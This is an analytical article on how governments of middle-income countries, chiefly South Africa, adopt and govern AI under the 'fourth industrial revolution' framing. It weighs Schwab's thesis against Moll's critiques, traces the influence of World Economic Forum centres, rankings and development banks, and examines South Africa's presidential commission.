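# How middle-income countries frame and govern AI as a fourth industrial revolution

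## The fourth industrial revolution thesis and the dispute over it

The fourth industrial revolution (4IR) is the thesis that digital, physical and biological technologies are merging, and that this has begun a new industrial era distinct from the computer revolution before it. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, popularized it in January 2016 at the Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Many governments have since described artificial intelligence (AI) as part of this revolution. Critics argue that no such revolution is under way, and some add that the phrase mostly serves the people who promote it.

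Governments that took up the language include those of South Africa, Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya. The World Bank classifies Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as upper-middle-income and India and Kenya as lower-middle-income. The lower band currently runs from $1,176 to $4,635 in annual gross national income per person and the upper one from $4,636 to $14,375, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists none of the five among the six economies that moved up a band in the latest annual update, which holds until June 2027.

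In *Selection and Salience*, the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting certain parts of what people perceive and making them more prominent in a text. A frame in his sense includes a diagnosis and a remedy. If a minister describes AI as a revolution that the country might miss, the problem is lateness and the remedy is faster adoption. If the minister describes the same systems as foreign products that nobody local has tested, the problem becomes a lack of oversight. Both descriptions can be accurate. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues analysed the framing of 49 AI policy documents in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, and a chapter in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence* identifies "revolution" as an emerging frame in AI policy, alongside that of a global race. Showing that a frame influenced spending or law requires evidence beyond its presence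 in a document.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so it affects many industries. Training one takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. As of late 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind and release many of their models for anyone to download. The World Bank classifies China as an upper-middle-income country, so a country's income per person does not determine whether it can build advanced models. But no developer in the five countries works at the frontier, and their ministries, firms and citizens depend on models built elsewhere.

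### Schwab's case

Schwab (2016), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, counts three earlier revolutions. The first ran from roughly 1760 to 1840, when the steam engine and the railways brought mechanical production. In the second, from the late nineteenth century into the early twentieth, electricity and the assembly line made mass production possible. The third began in the 1960s with semiconductors and mainframe computers, and continued through the personal computer to the internet of the 1990s. He dates the fourth from the turn of this century and characterises it by a mobile and ubiquitous internet, small cheap sensors, and AI and machine learning. He writes that it differs from the earlier three in its "fusion" of physical, digital and biological technologies, which combine and act on one another.

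Schwab acknowledges that some academics consider these developments part of the third industrial revolution, but he gives three reasons for treating them as a fourth. The first is velocity. He argues that change is now exponential, whereas in earlier revolutions it was linear, because the world is densely connected and each technology helps to produce the next. The second is breadth and depth, since many technologies combine and alter the economy, business, society and even "who" people are. The third is systemic impact, since whole systems change, across and within countries, companies and industries.

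Schwab's evidence for velocity is mostly about how quickly technologies spread. He writes that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, while the internet spread across the globe in less than a decade. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and by the end of 2015 there were as many as 2 billion smartphones. To show the scale of the change, he compares the three biggest companies in Detroit in 1990 with the three biggest in Silicon Valley in 2014. The two groups had similar revenues, at $250 billion and $247 billion, but the Silicon Valley companies employed 137,000 people, compared with 1.2 million in Detroit, and were worth about thirty times as much on the stock market.

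These striking numbers do not show that a fourth revolution has replaced the third. The internet is one of the technologies that define the third revolution on his own list, so its rapid spread, and the fortunes that companies made from it, are evidence that the third revolution was fast and large. His argument therefore depends on fusion, for which the book offers less evidence. He cites, for instance, designers who combine 3D printing with synthetic biology to "grow" objects, and he remarks that many of the innovations are in their infancy, so the fusion claim was largely a forecast in 2016.

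Schwab makes two other points that matter for countries outside the rich world. He concedes that earlier industrial revolutions are unfinished, since nearly 1.3 billion people had no electricity when he wrote and 4 billion, most of them in developing countries, had no internet access. He also argues that the new revolution is held back by weak leadership, with inadequate or absent institutions, and by the lack of a "consistent, positive and common narrative". He thinks such a narrative is essential to avoid a popular backlash. He writes that the great beneficiaries are those who provide intellectual or physical capital, and he links this to labour's falling share of national income. He does not treat technology as an outside force beyond human control, although elsewhere in the book he calls momentous change inevitable.

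### Industry 4.0

People often confuse 4IR with Industry 4.0, a narrower German programme for digitising manufacturing. The confusion is understandable, because *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0* (Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig, 2013) used the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" three years before the Davos meeting. There, the phrase meant that manufacturers would link their machines, warehouses and production lines into "cyber-physical systems", which exchange information and trigger actions without human intervention. A factory could then make a single customised item at a profit, or respond at short notice when a supplier failed.

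Kagermann and colleagues wanted Germany to remain the leading supplier of manufacturing equipment and to build a home market for the new systems. They set out eight areas for action, including technical standards, broadband, training and the organisation of work, and they expected an "evolutionary process". An official of the German trade union confederation sat in the working group, and a member of the metalworkers' union IG Metall was one of the core authors. The group presented its report to Chancellor Angela Merkel at the Hannover trade fair in April 2013, according to *Industrie 4.0* by acatech, Germany's national academy of engineering. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs' *Industrie 4.0* describes two research programmes worth close to €100 million and a standing platform of companies, researchers and unions.

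Schwab cites the German discussion of Industry 4.0 and treats smart factories as one part of something "much wider", which runs from gene sequencing to quantum computing. This scope makes the success or failure of 4IR much harder to judge than that of Industry 4.0, which has a sector, a set of standards to agree on and a competitive position to defend. The German plan also started from a strong machinery industry. In that plan, a country that imports its machine tools is mainly a customer, and it cannot simply copy the strategy under a broader name.

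### Moll's historical argument

Ian Moll, a research fellow at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, has made two arguments against the thesis, either of which could be right without the other. He argues on historical grounds that no fourth revolution is happening, and he also criticizes the political effects of talking about one.

*Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Moll, 2022) examines Britain between 1760 and 1850, which historians treat as the model case. Moll finds that machinery was only part of what happened. Merchants who had grown rich on cottage industry moved production into factories, impoverished country people followed the work into the towns, and enslaved people in the Americas grew the cotton. From this history he draws five features that any industrial revolution must show, and he accepts that the second (1865 to 1914) and third (from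 1969) had them. He applies the test to the present most compactly in the article *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: A New Ideology*, whose main title repeats Schwab's.

| Criterion | Britain, 1760–1850 | The present, on Moll's account |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The steam-powered textile factory, and transport for its goods | AI, robotics, machine learning and the internet of things have roots in the 1950s and 1960s |
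| Labour process | Workers operate large machines for mass production | Automation of factories and offices continues a trend from the 1980s |
| Workplace relations | Owners profit from factory labour, and a working class forms | Insecure work persists; temporary staff were already over a third of the workforce in rich countries by 1995 |
| Community | Newly poor rural people crowd into factory towns | Suburbs still divide by class and race, along lines from the 1970s |
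| Global economy | Slavery and colonial power sustain the cotton trade | Multinational companies still move work to wherever labour is cheapest |

Moll (2023) devotes a separate article, *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’*, to the technology criterion. He listed every technology credited to 4IR on more than 320 websites and in some 150 journal articles, then traced the popular ones back to their origins. The first digitally programmed industrial robot started work in a Connecticut foundry in 1961. A program was learning to play draughts in the 1950s. In the early 1980s, staff at Carnegie Mellon University wired up a vending machine so that they could check from their desks whether it had cold drinks, reputedly the first internet of things. Even blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin, uses a method that two researchers specified in 1991.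 Moll concludes that none of these is a groundbreaking invention of the present.

Moll answers the claim about fusion in a similar way, borrowing from Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer who published a book on the third industrial revolution in 2011. Rifkin pointed out that digitisation turns sounds, images, and physical and biological processes into information that a network can recombine. Computers have therefore been blurring the line between the physical, the digital and the biological for decades. Moll adds that technologies converge in every era, as spinning machines did with the steam engine in the first revolution and robotics did with machine learning in the 1980s.

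Moll's approach works well against Schwab's list but has problems as a general test for revolutions. Tracing a technology to its ancestors is little help in judging how much it will change. James Watt also improved an existing machine, yet Moll counts his engine as revolutionary because of what factories did with it. Moll also sets no threshold. He defends detailed historical description over an explicit model of change, so a reader cannot tell how far work or community life would have to shift to meet a criterion. He insists that industrial revolutions become apparent over the long run, and quotes with some approval a historian who wrote in 1922 that the change deserved its name because it was fundamental, whatever its speed. By that standard, nobody could have declared a fourth revolution in 2016, but it was also too early to rule one out in 2022, so Moll's evidence supports the weaker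 conclusion that Schwab had not shown one.

### Moll's argument about ideology

The political argument concerns why the phrase has succeeded. Moll reduces 4IR talk to a recipe: list about seven to fifteen technologies that sound new, declare their convergence unprecedented, announce that they will transform every part of life, and then invoke the earlier revolutions, each represented by a machine or two. Schwab's text fits the recipe closely. Moll explains the spread of such talk with the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea of hegemony, meaning dominance that rests mainly on the consent of the people under it. On this reading, the Forum speaks for economic elites whose free-market order lost credibility after the financial crisis of 2008–2009, and the promise of a new era restores some of it. The promise also leads people to attribute social change to technology, when political choices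 produce much of it.

Moll's best evidence is about jobs. In 2018 the Forum forecast that automation would remove 75 million jobs and create 133 million. Moll found that the researchers had asked senior corporate managers about future employment in their own companies, then presented the answers as a picture of work in general. He contrasts this with International Labour Organization figures for 2019, which show that about 2 billion of the world's 3.3 billion workers were in informal employment. A survey of large companies would miss most of these people, who make up much of the workforce in countries such as India and Kenya.

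This evidence shows that the Forum had an interest in optimism and that at least one influential forecast rested on a skewed sample. Schwab's own wish for a positive narrative to head off a backlash is also consistent with Moll's argument. But the claim that 4IR obscures inequality fits the later forecasts better than the 2016 book, which discusses inequality at some length, and Moll himself credits Schwab with caution on employment. Moll's argument also depends on the phrase having changed policy, which he does not measure. Many officials repeat it, but that does not show that they would have spent or legislated differently without it, and a government might simply attach it to plans it already had. Alison Gillwald, a policy researcher whom Moll quotes, has a less conspiratorial explanation, in which elites need not impose anything. She says the Forum's blueprints fill a vacuum in countries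 that have not publicly invested in working out what they want their own futures to look like.

### Ntlatlapa's reply

Ntlatlapa (2023) replies to Moll's 2023 article in *Defining the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, published in the same issue of the *South African Journal of Science*, and argues that Moll misreads the definition. Schwab and his leading South African ally, Tshilidzi Marwala, define 4IR by the confluence and fusion of technologies, whereas Moll examines technologies one at a time. Ntlatlapa suggests that Moll might have reached another conclusion if he had looked at artificial organs, or at devices that read and influence brain activity. Ntlatlapa also objects that the article covers only technical innovation and leaves out ethics and the disruption of work.

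Ntsibane Ntlatlapa wrote while working at the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution South Africa, part of the World Economic Forum's network of such centres. His employer has a stake in the concept, which is a reason to check his argument, and some of it holds up when checked.

Ntlatlapa is right about the definition, and showing that the individual technologies are old does not refute a claim that their combination is new. But Moll's article does address fusion. It quotes Schwab's sentence on it, gives convergence a short section, and discusses a brain-controlled prosthetic hand and brain implants before judging that such work remains within its own research fields. Moll deliberately left the wider social changes out of that article because he had dealt with them elsewhere. The more serious problem for Ntlatlapa is that he calls Moll's definition of an industrial revolution "very good",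 and that definition requires changes in society as well as in technology. Fusion could satisfy only the technological part. To satisfy the social part, artificial organs would have to change how people work and live on a large scale, and Ntlatlapa's one-page comment gives no evidence that they do.

Schwab's definition is coherent, but his case that anything had met it by the early 2020s is weak. Moll's broad idea of what a revolution involves holds up, and even Moll's critic accepts it.

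### AI progress since the dispute

The journal accepted Moll's article in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At that time, he could still describe chatbots as descendants of 1960s language processing and self-driving cars as unready for public roads. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. By late 2026, the best AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations.

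This considerably weakens the technological part of Moll's argument. He is right about the ancestry of today's models, which are neural networks, a technology that dates from 1957. But that ancestry now matters less, because a system that does a programmer's day of work has a different economic significance from one that plays draughts. The labour process, his next criterion, is clearly changing in at least one field, software, where engineers direct and review code that machines write. Changes in workplace relations and community life are harder to judge this early. In the global economy, the concentration of frontier AI in two countries looks so far like a continuation of the dependence Moll describes, and arguably a sharper form of it.

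None of this vindicates Schwab's thesis as he stated it. He expected a revolution from the fusion of many technologies, including AI, 3D printing, nanotechnology and energy storage. Instead, a single general-purpose technology, AI, seems to have pulled ahead of the rest. He also dated the start to around 2000, but the advances that now make the strongest case for a revolution came much later. If historians come to speak of a fourth industrial revolution, they may well mean something different from what he described at Davos.

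Someone can believe that AI is transformative and still think the 4IR thesis is a poor guide to policy. Such a guide has to help a government choose, for instance between paying for computing power and paying for electricity, or between courting a foreign developer and testing its models before schools use them. Schwab's advice to cooperate across sectors and share a common narrative rules out very few of these choices. His framework also puts every country inside the same revolution, although a finance ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta needs to understand early on how training a model differs from renting one. Because the framework is so loose, governments have to supply most of the content themselves, and South Africa's presidential commission even wrote its own definition of 4IR.

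## How the thesis reaches governments

Officials writing an AI plan usually have outside sources to draw on. The World Economic Forum invites governments into a network of 4IR centres, consultancies rank countries by readiness, development banks publish studies, and dozens of other countries have published their plans online. A ministry can pick up the language of a fourth industrial revolution from any of these. The sources differ in who pays for them and in how much evidence they leave, with the centres leaving the most.

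### The World Economic Forum's centres

In March 2017 the World Economic Forum set up the first of its 4IR centres, in San Francisco. It wanted governments and companies to draft and test rules for new technologies together, then offer the results to other countries. By June 2018, according to the Forum's *Brazil, Denmark, UAE Join Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), 61 businesses and start-ups had become partners or members. The governments of Bahrain, India, Japan, Rwanda and the United Kingdom had also joined, along with the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America. Brazil joined that month and agreed to send a fellow to San Francisco. It took part in a project on the internet of things (sensors and machines that exchange data over a network) and hoped to use the technology in farming, health, cities and industry.

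The Forum then set up centres in other countries. From 2018 it hosted centres in India and Japan itself. In January 2019 it began to add affiliates, which belong to a local host, and named Colombia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as the first three (World Economic Forum, 2019). Later hosts have included ministries in Rwanda and Azerbaijan, research institutes in Brazil and South Africa, and the employers' association of the Turkish metal industry.

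The World Economic Forum's *Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists what a member centre receives: access to experts, strategic guidance, examples of good practice, joint branding and international visibility. It does not list a fee, and who pays the running costs varies by country. In South Africa, the 2019 plan was for industry and the government to share them, with the government paying through the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body, according to Engineering News' *South Africa and World Economic Forum announce intention to establish 4IR Affiliate*. In Brazil, São Paulo state's secretary for economic development promised that private money would cover everything, Informe Manaus (2019) reported. Rio City Hall's *City Hall and World Economic Forum announce Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the cost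 of a planned centre in Rio de Janeiro at $3 million over three years but did not say who would pay.

A million dollars a year is a small expense for a national government, and smaller still if companies cover it. The companies gain regular contact with the officials who make technology policy. The corporate partners of Brazil's centre were AstraZeneca, the pulp producer Bracell, the electricity company Eletrobras, Meta and Qualcomm, according to the World Economic Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2022-2023* (2024). Qualcomm makes chips for the kind of connected devices the centre promoted, so it had a commercial interest in the centre's success. That interest is a reason to read the centre's advice carefully, although it is not evidence that Qualcomm shaped the advice.

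The centres in Rwanda and India are the most direct cases of a World Economic Forum body affecting what a government did. The Rwandan centre worked with the technology ministry and GIZ, the German development agency, to write the national AI policy. The Indian centre worked with the aviation ministry and two state governments to loosen the rules on drones, then ran more than 300 test flights and a pilot project that carried medical supplies to remote parts of the Himalayas. But these accounts come from the Forum, which compiled them from the centres' own reports and used the same publication to recruit new members, so successes are probably over-represented.

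Much of the network's other work has little to do with the fusion of technologies that Schwab described. Serbia's centre led a reform that replaced paper sick-leave forms with electronic ones. The centre in the Indian state of Telangana selected 140 students for a laboratory skills course, and the state government paid 85% of the cost. These projects may well be useful, but joining the network seems to commit a government to little more than the "fourth industrial revolution" label, since a digital ministry or a training agency could have run the same projects under another name.

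### Centres in the five countries

By June 2026 the network had 24 centres in 18 countries. India had three of them and South Africa one.

| Country | Centres in June 2026 | Closed centres |
|---|---|---|
| India | National centre (2018), hosted by the Forum; Telangana (2023), for health and life sciences; Andhra Pradesh (2026), for energy and cybersecurity | None |
| South Africa | Centre for Industry and Technology (2025), at the University of Pretoria | CSIR, Pretoria (2019–2023) |
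| Brazil | None | Institute for Technological Research, São Paulo (2020–2024) |
| Indonesia | None | None |
| Kenya | None | None |

Brazil's centre opened in April 2020 and closed in March 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's *C4IR Brazil*, which gives no reason for the closure. Its best-known project helped small manufacturers adopt digital tools. The centre tried its method on 10 companies and then on another 70, and the Forum claims a 200% return on investment within four and a half months. The Forum describes no comparison with similar companies that did not take part, so the figure is weak evidence that the method caused the gains. The industry ministry still planned to build the method into a national programme for 200,000 small and medium-sized firms by 2027, so the method could remain in use after the centre's closure.

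In June 2025 the mayor of Rio, Eduardo Paes, signed an agreement with the Forum for a new centre on AI and energy. He expected it to be fully operational in the second half of that year. A year later it was not among the Forum's 24 centres.

South Africa's first Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR) centre began with a breakfast meeting for companies in April 2019. The science minister, Mmamoloko Kubayi-Ngubane, told them that the country's future development probably depended on how fast it mastered 4IR technologies, Engineering News reported in *Fourth Industrial Revolution Centre launched in South Africa*. She framed the problem as lateness. The centre did the more modest work of assessing how digitally advanced small firms were, so that its partners could install connected devices to monitor the firms' operations.

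In January 2025, more than a year after the CSIR's centre had stopped, the World Economic Forum's *Three new centres for the fourth industrial revolution announced* (2025) introduced a replacement, the South Africa Centre for Industry and Technology. It has a new host and a new purpose, to help industry digitise and cut its carbon emissions. The CSIR is now one of its partners. The government still takes an interest. Two ministers appear in the photograph of the signing in the University of Pretoria's *World Economic Forum announces new Centre for Industry and Technology* (2025). Cape Argus' *This centre could revitalise SA manufacturing industry* (2025), a sponsored article, calls the new centre the first South African member of the network, although the CSIR had hosted the earlier centre for four years.

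The South African centre's name no longer includes the phrase "fourth industrial revolution". The phrase is also absent from the names of the five centres that joined in January 2026, in London, Paris, Abu Dhabi (two) and Andhra Pradesh. Three of those five focus mainly on AI. The Forum itself appears to be moving from the broad label towards AI.

The network is also less stable than its growth suggests. Of the 18 centres on the Forum's map in January 2024, seven had no successor in the network by June 2026, including those in Japan and Türkiye. None of the current 24 centres is in the United States, where the network began. Eight are in four Gulf states, which have ample public money to fund them.

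Governments often embrace the idea of a 4IR before they host a centre, so the centre may not be the cause of their policy. Kubayi-Ngubane was already convinced when she invited companies to pay for one. Because governments that like the idea are more likely to host a centre, enthusiasm and centres will go together even if the centres persuade nobody. Governments can also produce AI strategies without a centre, as Indonesia and Kenya have.

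### Rankings and surveys

A ranking turns a vague ambition into a list of things to do. The organisation that compiles it bears most of the cost, and governments are scored and ranked against their neighbours whether or not they asked to be. The World Economic Forum rebuilt its Global Competitiveness Index around the fourth industrial revolution in 2018 and added "4.0" to the name. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments by their readiness for AI, and its 2024 index awarded points for having a national AI strategy. A ministry can therefore raise its country's score by publishing a strategy, before spending anything on carrying it out.

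Rankings also fit well with the idea that a country is late, because some countries always rank behind others. A country can improve its schools and electricity supply and still fall several places if others improve faster. Readiness indexes are also built on the assumption that adoption is the goal, so a government that delays a technology to test it may look unready.

Some governments measure their own AI readiness. According to the World Economic Forum, Rwanda's AI policy made the country's 4IR centre responsible for an annual AI Readiness Index. The centre also helped to write the policy, so it would be measuring the progress of its own work, which is convenient but limits the independence of the assessment.

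Surveys work in a similar way, but they supply a forecast instead of a score. The Forum's 2018 jobs forecast, which Moll criticised, gave ministers a large number to quote. It is harder to show that a score or forecast changed a policy. The evidence would have to include at least an official who gave it as a reason for a decision, or a measure that addressed an indicator and had no other obvious purpose.

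### Development banks

Development banks lend to governments and also publish research for them. The African Development Bank published a study of the potential of 4IR in Africa in 2019, when few African governments had an AI strategy. The bank pays for such studies, and ministries can read them for free. A study like this can carry more weight than a consultancy's ranking because the bank also finances roads, power stations and digital networks. Officials who hope for a loan have a reason to describe their projects in the bank's vocabulary.

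This incentive is plausible, but it can change the wording of a proposal without changing the project. For example, a ministry may plan a fibre-optic cable for reasons unrelated to 4IR, then describe it as a 4IR investment in its application. The study would be better evidence of influence if a government had funded something that the bank recommended and no earlier national plan contained.

The banks also work with the World Economic Forum. The Inter-American Development Bank had joined the Forum's San Francisco centre by 2018, and the Forum lists the World Bank as a partner of its centres in India, Malaysia, Serbia and Ukraine. A minister who hears the same message from a bank and from the Forum may think the two opinions are more independent than they are.

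### Imitation and the 74 strategies

The cheapest way for a government to pick up the thesis is to read other countries' AI strategies, which are free and take only staff time to read. Canada published what many regard as the first national AI strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed that year. The number of countries with one reached 49 by the end of 2020 and 95 by the end of 2025. A plan that resembles Canada's is also easier to defend than one without a precedent.

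The most thorough comparison of these documents so far is by Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched for strategies from 205 countries and territories and kept only documents that dealt strictly with AI and covered a whole country. They had 74 national strategies after removing those that were inaccessible or not in English and adding updated versions as separate documents. They also analysed three regional strategies, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

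They read all the documents once to find recurring themes, and from these built a list of codes for goals (what a strategy sets out to achieve), approaches (how it plans to achieve them) and principles (the values it should respect). They then reread every strategy, copied the passages supporting each code into a spreadsheet, and scored each code 1 if it was present and 0 if it was absent. Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, received a 1 for supporting national research, partly because it mentioned new university courses in AI.

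| Content | Type | Strategies (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 | 92% |
| Build national capacity | Goal | 61 | 82% |
| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security | Goal | 15 | 20% |

Governments also agree little on how to involve the public and make law. Fewer than 30 strategies encouraged public consultation or concentrated on legislation and regulation, and fewer than 35 mentioned human dignity or diversity and inclusion among their principles. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments use similar high-level language about ethics and growth but differ over the commitments that would put the ethics into practice. They warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts ethical language but does little to act on it.

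A score of 1 means only that a subject appears, so a strategy with a funded research institute scores the same as one with a sentence about research. The low figure for human rights counts rights only as a goal. The codebook also includes rights as a principle, but the article gives no separate total for that, so the figure doesn't show that 51 strategies ignore rights. Faveri and Bhasin point out that national security may be scarce because governments put it in defence strategies instead.

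The restriction to English also affects coverage of the five countries. The article excludes Indonesia's strategy, which its appendix marks as being in Indonesian. The appendix does not mark the strategies of Brazil, India, Kenya and South Africa as non-English, and the article discusses Kenya's 2025 strategy by name. The strategies of Brazil, India and South Africa are probably among the 74 documents too, but the article does not list them. The text also reports 11 non-English exclusions, while the appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as being in other languages. Six of those 20 countries are in Latin America, so the results are a poor guide to that region.

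### Similar documents and imported ones

Policy convergence means that policies become more alike over time, while importation means that a government took part of its policy from somewhere else. Importation can produce convergence, but so can a common problem. For example, almost any country that wants to use AI will find that it has too few specialists and will propose research and training, so two ministries could arrive at the same proposal independently.

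The most common items in the table are the least useful as evidence of copying. Support for research appears in 71 of 74 strategies, partly because the category is so broad that a science ministry could hardly avoid it. With only three exceptions, the strategies were mostly alike on this point from the start and did not grow alike over time. The trend over time is also uncertain, because the sample has three strategies from 2017 and 18 from 2019, and the yearly totals for every code rise and fall with the number of publications. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this, and explain that percentages would be misleading with so few documents in some years. Their conclusion that convergence sped up after 2020 is therefore less well supported than the overall counts.

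The thesis may have reached governments in two ways. Early movers may have set the language that later governments used, and African states with little capacity of their own may have drawn on the African Union's strategy, which their national documents match closely. But the African Union endorsed its strategy in July 2024, and Rwanda's centre had helped to write a national policy by 2023. In cases like that, the continental document could have borrowed from the national ones.

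Kenya's 2025 strategy came later and could have followed the regional text. Faveri and Bhasin say its ambition to become Africa's leading AI hub reflects the Union's priorities. But Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, had already said that Rwanda aimed to be Africa's leading destination for developing trustworthy AI. The two countries cannot both lead, so the similar wording may owe more to rivalry than to a common template.

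The study was also not designed to trace 4IR. Its codebook has no category for the idea, and its definition of a strategy excludes plans that cover AI as one technology among several, as 4IR plans usually do. A government could therefore have fully accepted Schwab's thesis without these counts showing it. Faveri and Bhasin describe the causes of convergence as "underexplored".

Better evidence would name a source and show how an idea spread from it. One of the World Economic Forum's farming projects meets this standard. The Forum reports that India's centre tested digital tools with 7,000 chilli farmers in Telangana, and that Colombia's centre then adapted the project for 700 coffee, cacao and avocado farmers. For a national strategy, the equivalent would be drafts, minutes, the names of advisers, or a provision that suits another country but not the one that adopted it. South Africa's presidential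 commission left some evidence of this kind, because it surveyed foreign strategies before making its own recommendations.

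## South Africa's presidential commission, 2019–2020

President Cyril Ramaphosa announced a commission on 4IR in his 2018 State of the Nation Address. In October 2020 the communications minister, Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, published the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) in the Government Gazette, together with a much longer diagnostic report. Both reports reproduce a good deal of foreign material and usually name its origin, so readers can trace what the commissioners borrowed, what they changed and what they finally recommended.

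### Mandate and members

The terms of reference set nine tasks. The commissioners had to draft a national strategy that would make farming, finance, mining, manufacturing, information technology and science globally competitive. They also had to advise on research, skills, infrastructure, funding, small businesses and the digital divide, propose a body to coordinate the work, and suggest ways to measure its effects. Everything had to align with the National Development Plan, the government's programme for ending poverty and reducing inequality and unemployment by 2030. None of the tasks mentions safety, ethics or the protection of workers, although Ramaphosa wrote in his preface that the commission's purpose was to advise on both opportunities and risks.

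About 700 people applied to serve. Ramaphosa and the minister both said there were 33 commissioners, while the long report's executive summary gives 30. The report's two lists of members have 32 names each and differ in one, making 33 names in total, which supports the higher figure. Ramaphosa was the chairman but delegated the role to Ndabeni-Abrahams. His deputy was Tshilidzi Marwala, vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg and Schwab's leading South African ally. Brookings' *A national strategy for harnessing the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), which uses "we" for the government, describes the other members as start-up founders, academics, cybersecurity specialists, social scientists, trade unionists and people from the main economic sectors.

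Two of the commission's members, Shameel Joosub and Rob Shuter, ran the mobile operators Vodacom and MTN. Both companies helped pay for the commission's work, as did two universities. The commissioners urged the state to license 5G networks quickly, which stood to benefit both operators. This may still have been good advice, since only 54% of people in the country were online by the commission's count. The commissioners thank 60 organisations they consulted, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Deloitte and the trade union federation Cosatu. The list is alphabetical and stops at D, so it is probably incomplete.

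The members split the tasks among eight workstreams:

- infrastructure and resources
- science, technology and innovation
- economic and social impact
- human capital and the future of work
- industrialisation and commercialisation
- policy and law
- capital markets and financing
- integration, programme management and communications

The policy and law group had to work on the coordinating body and the digital divide. No group's brief mentions the regulation of AI.

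The commission began work in May 2019, according to the South African Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020). The Presidency's *President receives draft Diagnostic Report on 4IR* records that the commissioners presented a draft that November, with the final version due by the following February. They dated the long report March 2020 and handed over their recommendations on 6 August. By then the country was in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic, which had not begun when the commission started work, and Ramaphosa asked the commissioners to put 4IR at the centre of the economic recovery.

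### South Africa's place in the four revolutions

The commissioners adopt Schwab's sequence of four revolutions almost unchanged. From it they conclude that a country must take an active part in a revolution to benefit from it early, which South Africa failed to do three times. As examples, they claim that the steam engine reached South Africa sixty years after its invention in Britain, commercial flight sixty years after it began in the United States, and the internet after about seven years.

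The claim about flight is wrong. South African Airways was carrying passengers by 1934, twenty years after the first scheduled airline service in the United States. Even if the other two delays are about right, a fall from sixty years to seven suggests that new technologies now reach South Africa fairly quickly without a national strategy. The commissioners partly accept this. They answer doubts about South Africa's prospects by arguing that the speed of the new revolution and more open borders make its opportunities easier to reach.

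The commissioners' account of South Africa's past also fits poorly with the idea that the country is a latecomer. They write that South Africa is the most industrialised country in Africa, but that an "interrupted history" left most of its people poor and excluded. In this view, the technology arrived, but colonial rule and apartheid kept most people from its benefits. Faster adoption alone would not solve this problem, and the commissioners warn that it can widen the gap if it ignores inequality.

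The commission's most distinctive change to Schwab's history is the addition of the kingdom of Mapungubwe, which flourished from about 1075 to 1220 where South Africa, Botswana and Zimbabwe now meet. It had about 5,000 people at its height and traded gold and ivory across the Indian Ocean. The commission puts Kush, Mapungubwe and Timbuktu before the steam engine in its timeline to show that Africans had scientific and industrial capabilities long before Europe industrialised. The commissioners distinguish these capabilities from industrialisation, so they do not claim an earlier industrial revolution. They also remark that accounts of Mapungubwe have come to serve political and cultural ends.

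Mapungubwe is good evidence against the idea that Africans are naturally behind in technology, but it changes little else in the thesis. After Timbuktu, every entry on the timeline is from Europe or North America, including the one for the internet and AI, so South Africa still has to catch up with a revolution that began elsewhere.

### The "human-centric" definition

The commission asked South Africa to adopt its amended definition of the fourth industrial revolution (4IR). It defined 4IR as an era in which "people are using smart, connected and converged" cyber, physical and biological systems, along with smart business models, to reshape social, economic and political life. The definition keeps Schwab's fusion of technologies but describes people as doing the reshaping, an approach the commissioners call human-centric.

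This emphasis echoes the World Economic Forum, whose description of 4IR as a chance to create an "inclusive, human-centred future" the commissioners quote in the long report. They also say that South Africa's definition should match the global narrative. The amended definition does not specify which people do the reshaping, or how much has to change before an era counts as a revolution. Both a mobile phone company and a government that uses facial recognition to watch its citizens could satisfy it.

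The commissioners adapt the thesis more through the National Development Plan, calling 4IR a means to the country's economic and social goals and warning against pursuing technology for its own sake. This gives South Africa a test that Schwab's book lacks, since a project that does nothing to reduce poverty, inequality or unemployment would fail it. But this link also makes it easy to relabel old plans. The recommendations draw on an existing manufacturing strategy, and the skills chapter relies on more than 100 digital hubs that the government had already budgeted for.

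### Lessons from seven countries

The summary compares seven foreign strategies by competitive aim, human capital, industrial policy and supporting measures. The table below lists the competitive aim the commissioners saw in each strategy.

| Country | Strategy | Competitive aim |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Industrie 4.0 | Decentralised digital manufacturing |
| India | #AI4ALL | Technology leadership for inclusive growth |
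| Japan | Society 5.0 | Solving social problems with 4IR technologies |
| Malaysia | Industry4WRD | Digital manufacturing |
| Singapore | Smart Nation | Digitising all areas of life, especially public services |
| United Kingdom | Industrial Strategy | Global business leadership through AI |
| United Arab Emirates | Fourth Industrial Strategy | Becoming the world's hub and laboratory for 4IR |

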